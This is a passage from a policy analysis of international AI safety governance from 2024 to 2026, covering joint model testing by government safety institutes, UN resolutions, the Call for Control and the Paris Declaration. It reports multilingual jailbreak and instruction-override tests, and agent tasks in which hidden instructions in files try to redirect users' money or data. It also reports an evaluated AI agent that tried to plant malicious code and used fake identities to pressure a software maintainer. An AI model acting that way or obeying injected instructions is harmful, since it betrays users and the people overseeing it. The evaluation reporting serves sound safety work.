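A dispute in the autumn of 2026 showed how little control even the best-funded institute has over its own work. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the US government was already dictating which companies could have the newest models. In August the government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but a month later it had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

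On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request and that a British official confirmed the report. A senior American official said that the developers were "American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

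Anthropic appears to have complied. It had released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the government to widen access. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the British institute.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with Britain before release. Reuters called this a softer stance on international AI safety work (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, the interruption ended 17 days after the first report.

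The US government had asked for a delay, not a permanent ban, and a government has some reason to want to fix its own systems first if a new model can find weaknesses in them. But Britain had no right to insist on access, even though it was the Network's coordinator and one of America's closest allies. Access resumed because the White House changed its policy, which it could change again. Neither Reuters nor Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the Network with the reversal.

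This is a serious problem for the idea that capacity building will lead to shared rules on AI safety. Britain already has the trained staff, money and software that a donor might help Kenya acquire. These resources let Britain do good work when companies cooperate, but they did not secure its access to the companies' models.

### Participation and stated positions

The Network has had modest success with participation. Kenya has a permanent team and a voice in technical work that it would probably not have joined otherwise, and its contribution grew from reviewing answers to writing tests. But no other developing country has joined the Network since, and the three papers that members published to accompany the July 2026 meeting in Seoul came from Singapore, Canada and France, not Kenya.

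The evidence on stated positions is weaker. Kenya supported safe and trustworthy AI at the UN eight months before the Network's first meeting, so signing the mission statement was not a change of view. Its most distinctive position since then has been on the environmental sustainability of AI, which is not among the Network's four founding priorities. In December 2025, Kenya proposed and won the first UN resolution on the subject. There is no public sign that Kenya's work in the Network led it to accept a safety rule it had previously resisted.

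The United States, which had more expertise than almost any other member, changed its position most clearly. In 2024 it chaired a network devoted to safety, and by 2026 it was promising to advance American values and interests in the network. An election explains this shift much better than any change in capacity.

### A small group or a wide one

CSIS argued for keeping the group small because a few capable institutes can agree faster, and members without technical expertise would make cooperation harder. It suggested that new members be required to show a minimum level of skill and that those who contribute more have more say. Microsoft funded the report, and large AI developers like Microsoft benefit when a few friendly governments settle on one set of tests, though that does not make the argument wrong.

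Trust is another reason. Some test results could help an attacker, and the law may prevent institutes from sharing sensitive information about models even with one another. Testing can also go wrong. In July 2026 an AI agent that the British institute was evaluating tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The British institute is among the most experienced in the world, so leaving dangerous tests to experienced institutes might not prevent such incidents.

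Critics of keeping the group small worry about who writes the rules. Adan and colleagues argue that organisations that already have computers and model access have drafted most standards for independent evaluation, and that these standards may rest on assumptions that do not hold in poorer countries. Opoku considers the Network one of the places where governments define global AI norms, and wants more African countries to seek seats. CSIS itself accepted that developing countries might notice risks the founders missed. Kenya's fraud and phishing tasks, for example, brought regional risks into the July 2025 test.

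A small group seems well suited to working out how to test a model, since the work is slow and technical and few governments can yet do it. It is much less suited to deciding which risks are acceptable, because people in every country will live with the consequences. In cyber diplomacy, the General Assembly and later the open-ended groups let other states accept, question or amend what a few experts had written. The Network has no equivalent. CSIS proposed partnerships with bodies such as the G20 for countries that could not yet join, and Kenya's planned African initiative might serve the same purpose in Africa if other governments there get a say in what the institutes test.

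## Joint tests and shared standards for evaluating AI models

Between October 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network carried out three joint testing exercises, and in 2026 they published what they had agreed about testing. They used the exercises mainly to try out testing methods and paid less attention to how particular models scored. The record is therefore useful evidence on whether governments that solve technical problems together reach agreement, and what they agree on.

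### November 2024: three institutes test one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise as a trial before the Network's opening meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results and the reasons they differed.

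One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but the American team measured 96.4 percent accuracy and the Singaporean team 89.9. The institutes then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the model's final answers differently and set different limits on the length of its output. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, while Britain's was 94.8.

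Scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer, differed by more than nine points. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and got 82.7. Singapore gave basic instructions with four examples and got 77.5, while Britain gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3. The teams had varied their prompts on purpose to see how much it mattered, so debugging cannot close a gap like this. Institutes have to agree beforehand how much effort to put into getting the best out of a model.

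The American institute also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

### February 2025: safeguards in ten languages

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards still work in languages other than English. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in nine languages. Many were requests to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, for help with crimes, invasions of privacy or copyright violations. Others were attempts to trick the models into ignoring their instructions.

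Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, including English. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. Members' staff then read the answers in the languages they knew and found 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The models usually did slightly worse in the other languages than in English, but some gaps were much larger. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English.

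Britain led a separate set of tests of AI models' hacking skills. This time the members agreed on prompts and testing software before they began. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results. In this small but clear case, shared technical experience led governments to a common way of working.

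### How a model judge and human graders disagreed

People take a long time to read thousands of answers, so testers often have another AI model grade them. In the February exercise, members compared this "judge" model's grades with those of their own staff.

| Language | Cases in which the judge and human graders differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
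| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

Japan published enough detail to show how such differences can change a safety score. Its staff and the judge both graded 400 answers from each model to prompts about crime, privacy and copyright.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that human graders found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, answers that the judge accepted | 40 | 19 |
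| Share acceptable according to human graders | 80% | 93% |
| Share acceptable according to the judge | 90% | 97% |

The judge missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of the second's. It never rejected an answer that the human graders accepted. Japan's institute thought the judge was promising as a first screen, but relying on it alone would have made both models look safer than they were.

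Across the ten languages, the judge erred most often on answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. In one French example, a model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password, but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The judge marked the secret as protected, even though the reply contained the password.

Human graders disagreed too. Korea's four reviewers often differed, and sometimes changed their minds on rereading an answer. English and French graders read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the details were specific enough to act on. Canadian staff pointed out that copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violations asked for something legal there. A better judge model could fix the password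 error, but it couldn't resolve disagreements caused by differences in national law.

The graders could also see which model had written each answer and how the judge had scored it. This may have biased their labels towards the judge's and made the judge look more reliable. In the next exercise, Singapore kept the judges' scores off the main grading sheet.

### July 2025: AI agents

In the third exercise, members tested agents, AI systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led one set of tests, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and Britain led the other, on hacking, according to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

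Singapore's part had 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. A third group was vague enough that a careful agent would ask a question before acting. Averaged across the languages, the larger of two agents passed about 46 percent of tasks and the smaller about 23 percent. The scores were low partly because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool incorrectly.

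Two judge models graded the agents, and both were less reliable than the judge in February. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that their average disagreement with human graders was about 23 and 28 percent, rising to 41 percent for the worst combination of judge and language. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kiswahili had been among the four best languages in February, so a judge that grades chat answers well in one language may still grade agents badly in that language. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models and tasks.

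Some of the disagreements were about what an agent ought to do. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask for more details, human graders failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. Members also found it hard to decide whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. They had to take a view on such questions before counting passes and failures, so they were already making small decisions about acceptable behaviour.

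In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied the settings on two open models to see which ones affected the results. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and few of the other changes had a clear effect. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. One model did worse when testers raised its "temperature", which makes answers more random. The Network's two accounts differ on which model this was. It is Model E in Seah and colleagues' account and Model F in the shorter summary. Results also varied by chance. For 45 of the 79 tasks on the easier benchmark, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single run could easily be misleading.

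The models in all three exercises are now well behind the best models, but newer agents still do worse outside English. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on a benchmark they had translated into ten languages, mostly by machine. Every agent did worse in these languages than in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points, and larger models did not close the gap. The test measures ability rather than safety, but it supports the Network's decision to test in many languages.

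### Who set the rules of the tests

The institutes that led each exercise also ran its main tests and built the tools for analysing them. By Adan and colleagues' count, only Singapore and Britain led and ran models in all three exercises. Other members discussed the definitions of harm, but Singapore wrote the grading guides and ran its judges on its own platform.

Adan and colleagues point out that this automatic scoring worked worst for languages whose speakers had little control over it. Kenya did not set the scoring for Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part, although members tested Hindi and Telugu. The records do not show that this division of work caused the errors, but native speakers were best placed to notice them. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead the work on at least one category of harm, including deciding how to score it, and get direct access to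 the models. Joint tests would then build more capacity, but it would be harder to keep the scoring consistent.

### What members agreed in San Diego

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight areas of consensus the following February, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it.
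- They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test.
- They should choose settings that suit the purpose, such as finding a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
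- They should state how uncertain the results are and make tests resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Several of the eight points match problems in the exercises. The three institutes traced the gap in their maths scores only because they could read one another's code and logs, and the two multilingual exercises explain why languages are on the list. This is reasonable evidence that joint work helped members agree, but governments would have had little reason to resist any of the eight points.

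Much of the text may also come from one member's existing work. NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and wrote that it reflected many of the American centre's own efforts, including draft guidance on automated tests. Other members may have agreed because the Americans had a good draft ready. Joint testing may have contributed too, but the published record doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

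Members and companies left five questions open: what to prioritise with limited money and staff, which information to withhold, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it, and whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the ability under test could lead to harm in the real world. The last question is the most important for safety rules, because without a risk model a government cannot judge from a high score on a hacking test how worried to be.

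### The best practice document of July 2026

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers automated tests of language models, mostly tests of ability, and follows the order in which an evaluator would work.

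| Step | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Set the objective | Decide why to run the test and define exactly what it should measure |
| Choose benchmarks | Check that the questions fit the objective, have a suitable difficulty and are unlikely to have been in the model's training data |
| Design the protocol | Choose the prompts, settings and scoring, and balance thoroughness against cost |
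| Draw out the model's ability | Improve the prompts on one set of questions, then report results on a separate set |
| Write the code | Label each version and document known limitations |
| Run the test | Start with small runs and keep complete logs |
| Debug | Look for cheating, signs that the model has recognised a test, and faulty copies of the model |

The fourth step guards against the common mistake of adjusting prompts until a model does well on certain questions, which makes its score on those questions too high. Members suggest using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final result. They also advise checking any judge model against human graders on a representative sample, as their own staff did in 2025.

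The guidance does not cover safeguard testing, agents, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most of what members tested in February and July 2025 therefore falls outside it, although members note that many of the steps also apply to agents. The guidance fits the ability tests of November 2024 much better, so members have agreed most fully on the tests that provide the least evidence about whether a model will behave safely. Starting with ability tests makes sense because members had found agents harder to test, and UK AISI says agents will get particular attention in the next round of guidance.

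Interpreting results is also out of scope. Members do not set a level of dangerous ability that should stop a release, or say what a developer must do if its model does badly. Of the three papers that accompanied the Seoul meeting, France's comes closest to addressing this problem, because it advises evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Canada's paper argues for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone misuse a model, and Singapore's explains how to build realistic tests of whole systems.

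### Formal standards at ISO and IEC

A much larger group of countries can help write AI standards through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The two organizations set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as the committee's secretariat and Wael Diab, also from the United States, as its chair until the end of 2027.

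In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, participating members vote on drafts and are expected to contribute to the work, while observing members can follow it and comment. The committee listed 22 participating members in an early presentation. By December 2020, ISO counted 31, plus 16 observers. The committee had by then published six standards and was working on 22 more.

These totals show that participation grew, but they do not separate developing countries from rich ones. Even a list of countries would be a weak measure of active participation, since a standards body can hold a seat without having an expert free to argue over a draft. The totals also cannot show what support for poorer members has achieved, which would require knowing which delegations received help, whether they then proposed more changes, and how many of those changes reached the published standard. Delegations can also have influence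 through workshops. ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee, reports that SC 42 has started several projects based on ideas from its workshops, and raising a concern there may be cheaper for a small delegation than joining a drafting group.

### Agreeing how to measure and agreeing what to allow

Suppose two governments run the same test and agree that a model can break into a well-defended network in 30 of 100 attempts. One may still forbid the developer to release it, while the other may let the developer sell it to security companies or want it for its own intelligence service. To agree on what to allow, they would also have to settle how much risk is too much, what a developer must do when a model exceeds that level, and who will check.

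The Network's members have mostly avoided these questions. They published the February 2025 results with a warning not to treat them as showing whether any system "is unsafe or appropriate for release". The warning was sensible for an experimental test, but their later guidance doesn't cover release decisions either.

Shared measurement could still lead to shared limits, because a limit is of little use if each country measures differently. With a pass mark of 80 on the 2024 reading test, the model would have passed when the American institute tested it and failed when the other two did. Common methods would also let governments check one another's claims, as members of the missile control regime can. Joint tests might even give governments a shared view of the danger, if officials from several countries watched the same model do something alarming.

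The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, according to a footnote in the Network's guidance. Better methods should make those requirements easier to apply. But the EU adopted its rules before the Network finished its guidance, so the rules created a need for better measurement rather than resulting from it. ASEAN members likewise accepted the cyber norms before they wrote their checklist.

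The opposing argument is that work on measurement can replace a decision about limits. Governments can point to meetings, joint tests and published guidance as progress on AI safety without restricting any developer. This worry is reasonable given the Network's turn towards trust and adoption and the American centre's aim of supporting voluntary standards. Automated testing may add to the problem. Members warn that it can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily, which may not be what matters most for safety.

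Supporters of the Network could reply that the technical work has not displaced an agreement on binding limits, because nobody was about to make one. That is probably true of the United States, but it is less clear for the other members, some of which might have agreed on limits among themselves if they had not needed to keep the United States involved.

So far the exercises support only a narrow version of the claim about capacity building. Members that worked together on tests came to agree on better ways to test and corrected errors. The published record does not show any of them changing its view of which models a developer may release. The French institute's advice to start from the decision is hard to follow until a government has said which test result would stop a release.

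## AI capacity building and safety commitments among governments, 2024 to 2026

Which AI models a company may release is a political question, and heads of government began to address it publicly in 2026. Over the same period, the UN, China and the United States all offered to help other countries with AI. If such help leads to agreement, the governments that received or expected it should be prominent among those making safety commitments.

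### The two resolutions of 2024

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, a US-led text on safe, secure and trustworthy AI that Kenya co-sponsored. On 1 July it adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese text on capacity building. Both passed without a vote, and the United States and China backed each other's drafts. In 2018, by contrast, the United States and Russia had voted against each other's cyber resolutions.

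| | US-led resolution | China-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Encourages states to have systems tested and risks reduced before release, and to let outsiders report flaws | Repeats the aim of safe and trustworthy AI but adds little on how to achieve it |
| Help for developing countries | Calls for technical assistance and other support to close digital divides | Makes this the main subject, including training, shared knowledge and technology transfer on agreed terms |
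| Most pointed passage | States should not use AI that cannot comply with human rights law | States should provide a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, probably a reference to American export controls |

States could easily accept both texts because neither is binding, covers military AI, or limits what a model may be able to do. The American sponsors also built their text around sustainable development, which gave poorer countries a reason to support a resolution on safety. As with the 2010 cyber report, the prospect of help may have made agreement easier, but governments had received little help when they agreed.

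In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus. This broad agreement on digital policy called for a scientific panel on AI, a regular dialogue among governments, and options for financing capacity building. Members set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, again by consensus.

### What the donors offer

The UN's most ambitious plan is a global fund to give developing countries basic AI capacity. Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion for it at India's AI summit in February 2026. He also said there that a few wealthy countries or billionaires must not decide AI's future, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). Governments and companies have yet to show that they will pay the $3 billion. Five months later, diplomats in Geneva were still calling for investment, and the meeting's chairs did not include the fund among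 the points on which they saw states converging. UN members had also discussed a cyber fund for years without creating one.

American AI assistance to other countries has changed with the administration. In September 2024 the State Department and a group of American technology companies announced more than $100 million for AI access and training abroad. The Trump administration has put more weight on exports and supply chains. Its main initiative, Pax Silica, is a non-binding partnership on semiconductors, AI and rare earths that had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. The State Department then advertised three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The grants are for a system to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with Panama's ports, which may be useful to Panama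 but won't help governments test AI models.

The same administration objects to UN governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* reports that the United States also refused a ministerial declaration by the G20's digital economy group in Cape Town that month, so the group issued only a chair's statement. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting no.

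China presents itself as the major power that shares AI with other countries. In 2024 it announced an action plan with training workshops for developing countries, and it and Zambia lead a group of friends of AI capacity building at the UN. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The conference where they signed called for "giving prominence" to capacity building in global AI governance (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). Chinese planners also published an action plan with eight areas of cooperation, one of which is security governance.

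Experts whom Brookings convened that month criticised the new organisation for having no Western members and few African ones, and some thought it was mostly for show. The experts thought China had delivered more capacity by releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt, than by diplomacy. They also criticised Pax Silica, which had no public roadmap. After Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

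Cyber donors paid for courses on the norms themselves, and the Council of Europe trained judges on its own convention. Much of the AI help instead provides access to chips, models and connectivity, and the skills to use them. A health ministry benefits from getting a cheap Chinese or American model, but its officials don't learn from this how to judge whether the next model is dangerous. If capacity building changes minds through better understanding or professional contact, most current offers provide little of either.

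### What developing countries ask for

The best evidence on governments' priorities comes from preparations for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

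ITU does not separate rich governments from poor ones, so the ranking cannot show how often developing countries asked for protection from advanced models. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, they did ask for computing power, data, skills and stronger institutions, so that countries can develop and govern AI as well as use it. Participants in an earlier round of talks stressed much the same needs, plus financing. But *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) also records a complaint that countries share no definition of harm, no safety thresholds and no evaluation methods. Participants therefore did discuss safety, though usually in terms of trust, accountability and common tests.

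Unequal access to computing power helps explain the demand for it. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, told the Geneva session on safety that in 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States held about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15 percent. She argued that whoever owns the computers also influences which risks people measure, which languages they test and whose safety certificates count. In the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, she also cites the scientific panel's finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions on AI.

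On this argument, capacity and safety are a single problem, because a country without computers or experts has to accept other people's word that a model is safe. She proposed what she called minimal viable interoperability. Before the next Dialogue, states would agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways to test in many languages. Later they might recognise one another's tests and audits.

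Even agreeing on shared terms would take work. A speaker from the Indian company Infosys described an attempt to match different rules using AI. Under an international standard, "transparency" meant that a developer could explain its model, whereas under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. A Japanese official was more hopeful, saying that Japan and ASEAN countries had compared the G7's code of conduct for AI developers with ASEAN's own framework and found far more similarities than gaps.

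Developing countries also want a say in AI rules, which money cannot fully replace. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke (2026) explains why many of them prefer the UN to smaller groups of states. He used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. In his account, these governments have spent years trying to correct tax and debt rules that others wrote, and they want to avoid depending on AI rules they had no part in making. Such a government may refuse a sensible safety standard if a few rich states present it as finished, however much training comes with it.

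### The panel's warning and the Dialogue's conclusions

The UN chose the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, chair the panel. In its preliminary report, released a week before the Geneva meeting, the panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Some experts at the Brookings event thought the report had widened the UN's attention beyond capacity building to include safety and security.

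Delegations from 163 countries took part in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is more than the number of states that spoke in any session of the second cyber working group, although attending requires less of a delegation than speaking. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify that developers meet them.

The Dialogue's two chairs then summarized where they thought views were converging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas: AI's promise and its wide effects, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. The safety of frontier models is not among them, probably because the chairs kept to points that nobody would dispute. Ignorance of the subject is an unlikely reason, since governments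 had heard the panel's warning and spent a morning on safe AI. A summary by two ambassadors is weaker evidence of agreement than a negotiated text, because no state had to accept its wording.

The Dialogue may gain more authority later. UN members will review the Global Digital Compact between October 2027 and August 2028, and Oweke notes that they could then let the Dialogue negotiate an outcome, begin work on a legal instrument, or close the Dialogue down.

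### The Call for Control

Eleven weeks after Geneva, a smaller group of leaders was much more direct. On 21 September 2026 Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which he and Norway's prime minister had led. The leaders cited recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real systems. They asked for three things:

- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
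- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model's abilities cross a threshold.

The second request comes closest to combining capacity building with safety commitments, although the leaders promised no money for it. They treated access to evaluation as part of a safety system, and also wanted oversight that does not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

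Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. By mid-October there were more than 30 signatories, mostly in Europe, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees.

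Five of the first 20 countries to sign the Call are on the OECD's list of states eligible for development aid: Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. Eligibility is only a rough proxy for having received help with AI, but it allows a comparison with the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 27 states signed a statement on severe AI risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* lists the signatories. Nine of the 27 were eligible for aid: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. Of those nine, only Kenya and Türkiye were also among the first signatories of the Call.

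Two years of AI capacity building therefore did not increase the number of developing countries supporting a safety text. The comparison is limited because the organisers approached different governments and the Call is more demanding than the Seoul statement. Later signatories may also have changed this result. Kenya had already signed in Seoul, before it joined the network of AI safety institutes, so its signature on the Call is not evidence that it changed its position.

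Some governments accepted American offers and still signed the Call, which the United States did not join. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Call in September. Morocco had similarly taken training on the Budapest Convention and then voted for Russia's cybercrime resolution.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day. The signatories made commitments in three areas.

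They will establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might include test tools and results. They think the network of safety institutes could help make methods and results accessible to countries in different regions.

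On accountability, they promised strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and put in place ways to shut a model down, including during training or internal use. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible when a model causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

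The signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify serious cyber and AI control incidents and in sharing information about them quickly. Governments will offer secure channels for whistleblowers. But the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they have not yet created any duty to report to anyone abroad.

The shutdown promise is the most concrete of these because it applies inside companies before release, but the signatories did not say which danger signs should trigger a shutdown. Other promises have broad exceptions. The leaders behind the Call had wanted mandatory testing, whereas developers in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing arrangements. The effect of the promise to obey national standards depends on the standards themselves. In the United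 States, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

Getting companies to sign may have required a weaker text. The Call is stronger, but most of its signatories have no frontier developer to restrain. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three developers with the strongest public models, signed only the weaker text.

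### Who signed in Paris

| Government | Company based there that also signed | Eligible for development aid | Signed the Call at its launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | – | No | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere | No | Yes |
| Finland | – | No | Yes |
| France | Mistral AI | No | No |
| Japan | – | No | No |
| Netherlands | – | No | Yes |
| Norway | – | No | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | – | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Synthesia | No | No |

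The other six companies are Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Black Forest Labs from Germany, and Domyn from Italy. Two-thirds of the companies therefore come from countries whose governments did not sign. The American developers made promises to foreign governments that the US government has not joined.

Sierra Leone is the only signatory that is a typical aid recipient. Its signature alone doesn't show whether capacity building played a part, so it would be worth studying which officials handled the Declaration, who had advised or trained them, and whether the government had a view on frontier models before 2026. Bahrain is too rich to qualify for development aid and had already signed the Call, so its signature provides little evidence that aid leads to agreement.

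A country's absence from the Paris text is also hard to interpret. Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa had signed the Call in September and are unlikely to have turned against AI safety within seven weeks. They may not have been at the meeting, or may have disliked a text that gave companies so much discretion.

### The absences that matter most

The United States matters most because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are all subject to its laws. Capacity-building aid cannot bring it into an agreement, because it already has more expertise than any other country. It signed the Seoul statement in 2024 but did not sign in Paris, so it has moved away from such commitments while its technical knowledge grew. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign in Paris either, which leaves out one of the three strongest developers altogether.

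Chinese developers make the best open models, and no Chinese company signed in Paris. Lack of understanding does not explain this well, since the experts at Brookings pointed out that Chinese law already uses the risk categories of the international AI safety reports. They disagreed about whether Chinese leaders would take catastrophic risk seriously without clear evidence of far more general AI. Foreign training would make little sense as a response to that, because China is itself a donor. The experts thought that UN talks would achieve little unless the two powers cooperated on specific matters, such as responding to incidents involving open models.

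India's absence is different. It signed in Seoul and hosted a summit in 2026, but it was missing from both the Call's first list and the Paris Declaration. India already has many engineers. It might want shared access to computers, but it would probably be more interested in a real role in writing the rules.

Britain, France and Japan did not sign the Call at its launch, but all three signed in Paris seven weeks later. In the meantime, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Three days after Paris, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The three governments changed what they would sign without first becoming more capable. The different wording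 and the presence of their own companies probably mattered more.

Aid is most likely to work with governments that are interested but short of staff, such as Nigeria and Rwanda, which signed in Seoul but were not on the Call's first list. A few trained officials could help such a government decide whether to join. Its signature would make the group more representative but would not directly restrain a laboratory in California. The effect could be larger if many importing countries refused to buy models that had not passed an independent test, because developers would then have a commercial reason to comply. The need for evaluators these governments trust is the strongest practical argument for building testing capacity in countries without frontier developers. No group of developing countries has yet made such a demand, and those that depend on American or Chinese models may be afraid to.

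### Cyber diplomacy as a model

Several authors think AI governance should borrow from cyber diplomacy. In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, a report for the Paris Peace Forum, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) credit cyber diplomacy with building trust through consensus, establishing that international law applies in cyberspace, involving companies and civil society, and improving practical cooperation. They also acknowledge that it was slow, produced overlapping frameworks, and has been poor at holding anyone to account. Because AI had not yet changed the basic nature of cyberattacks, they proposed adapting existing cyber rules where possible and making new ones only for severe risks that those rules cannot handle.

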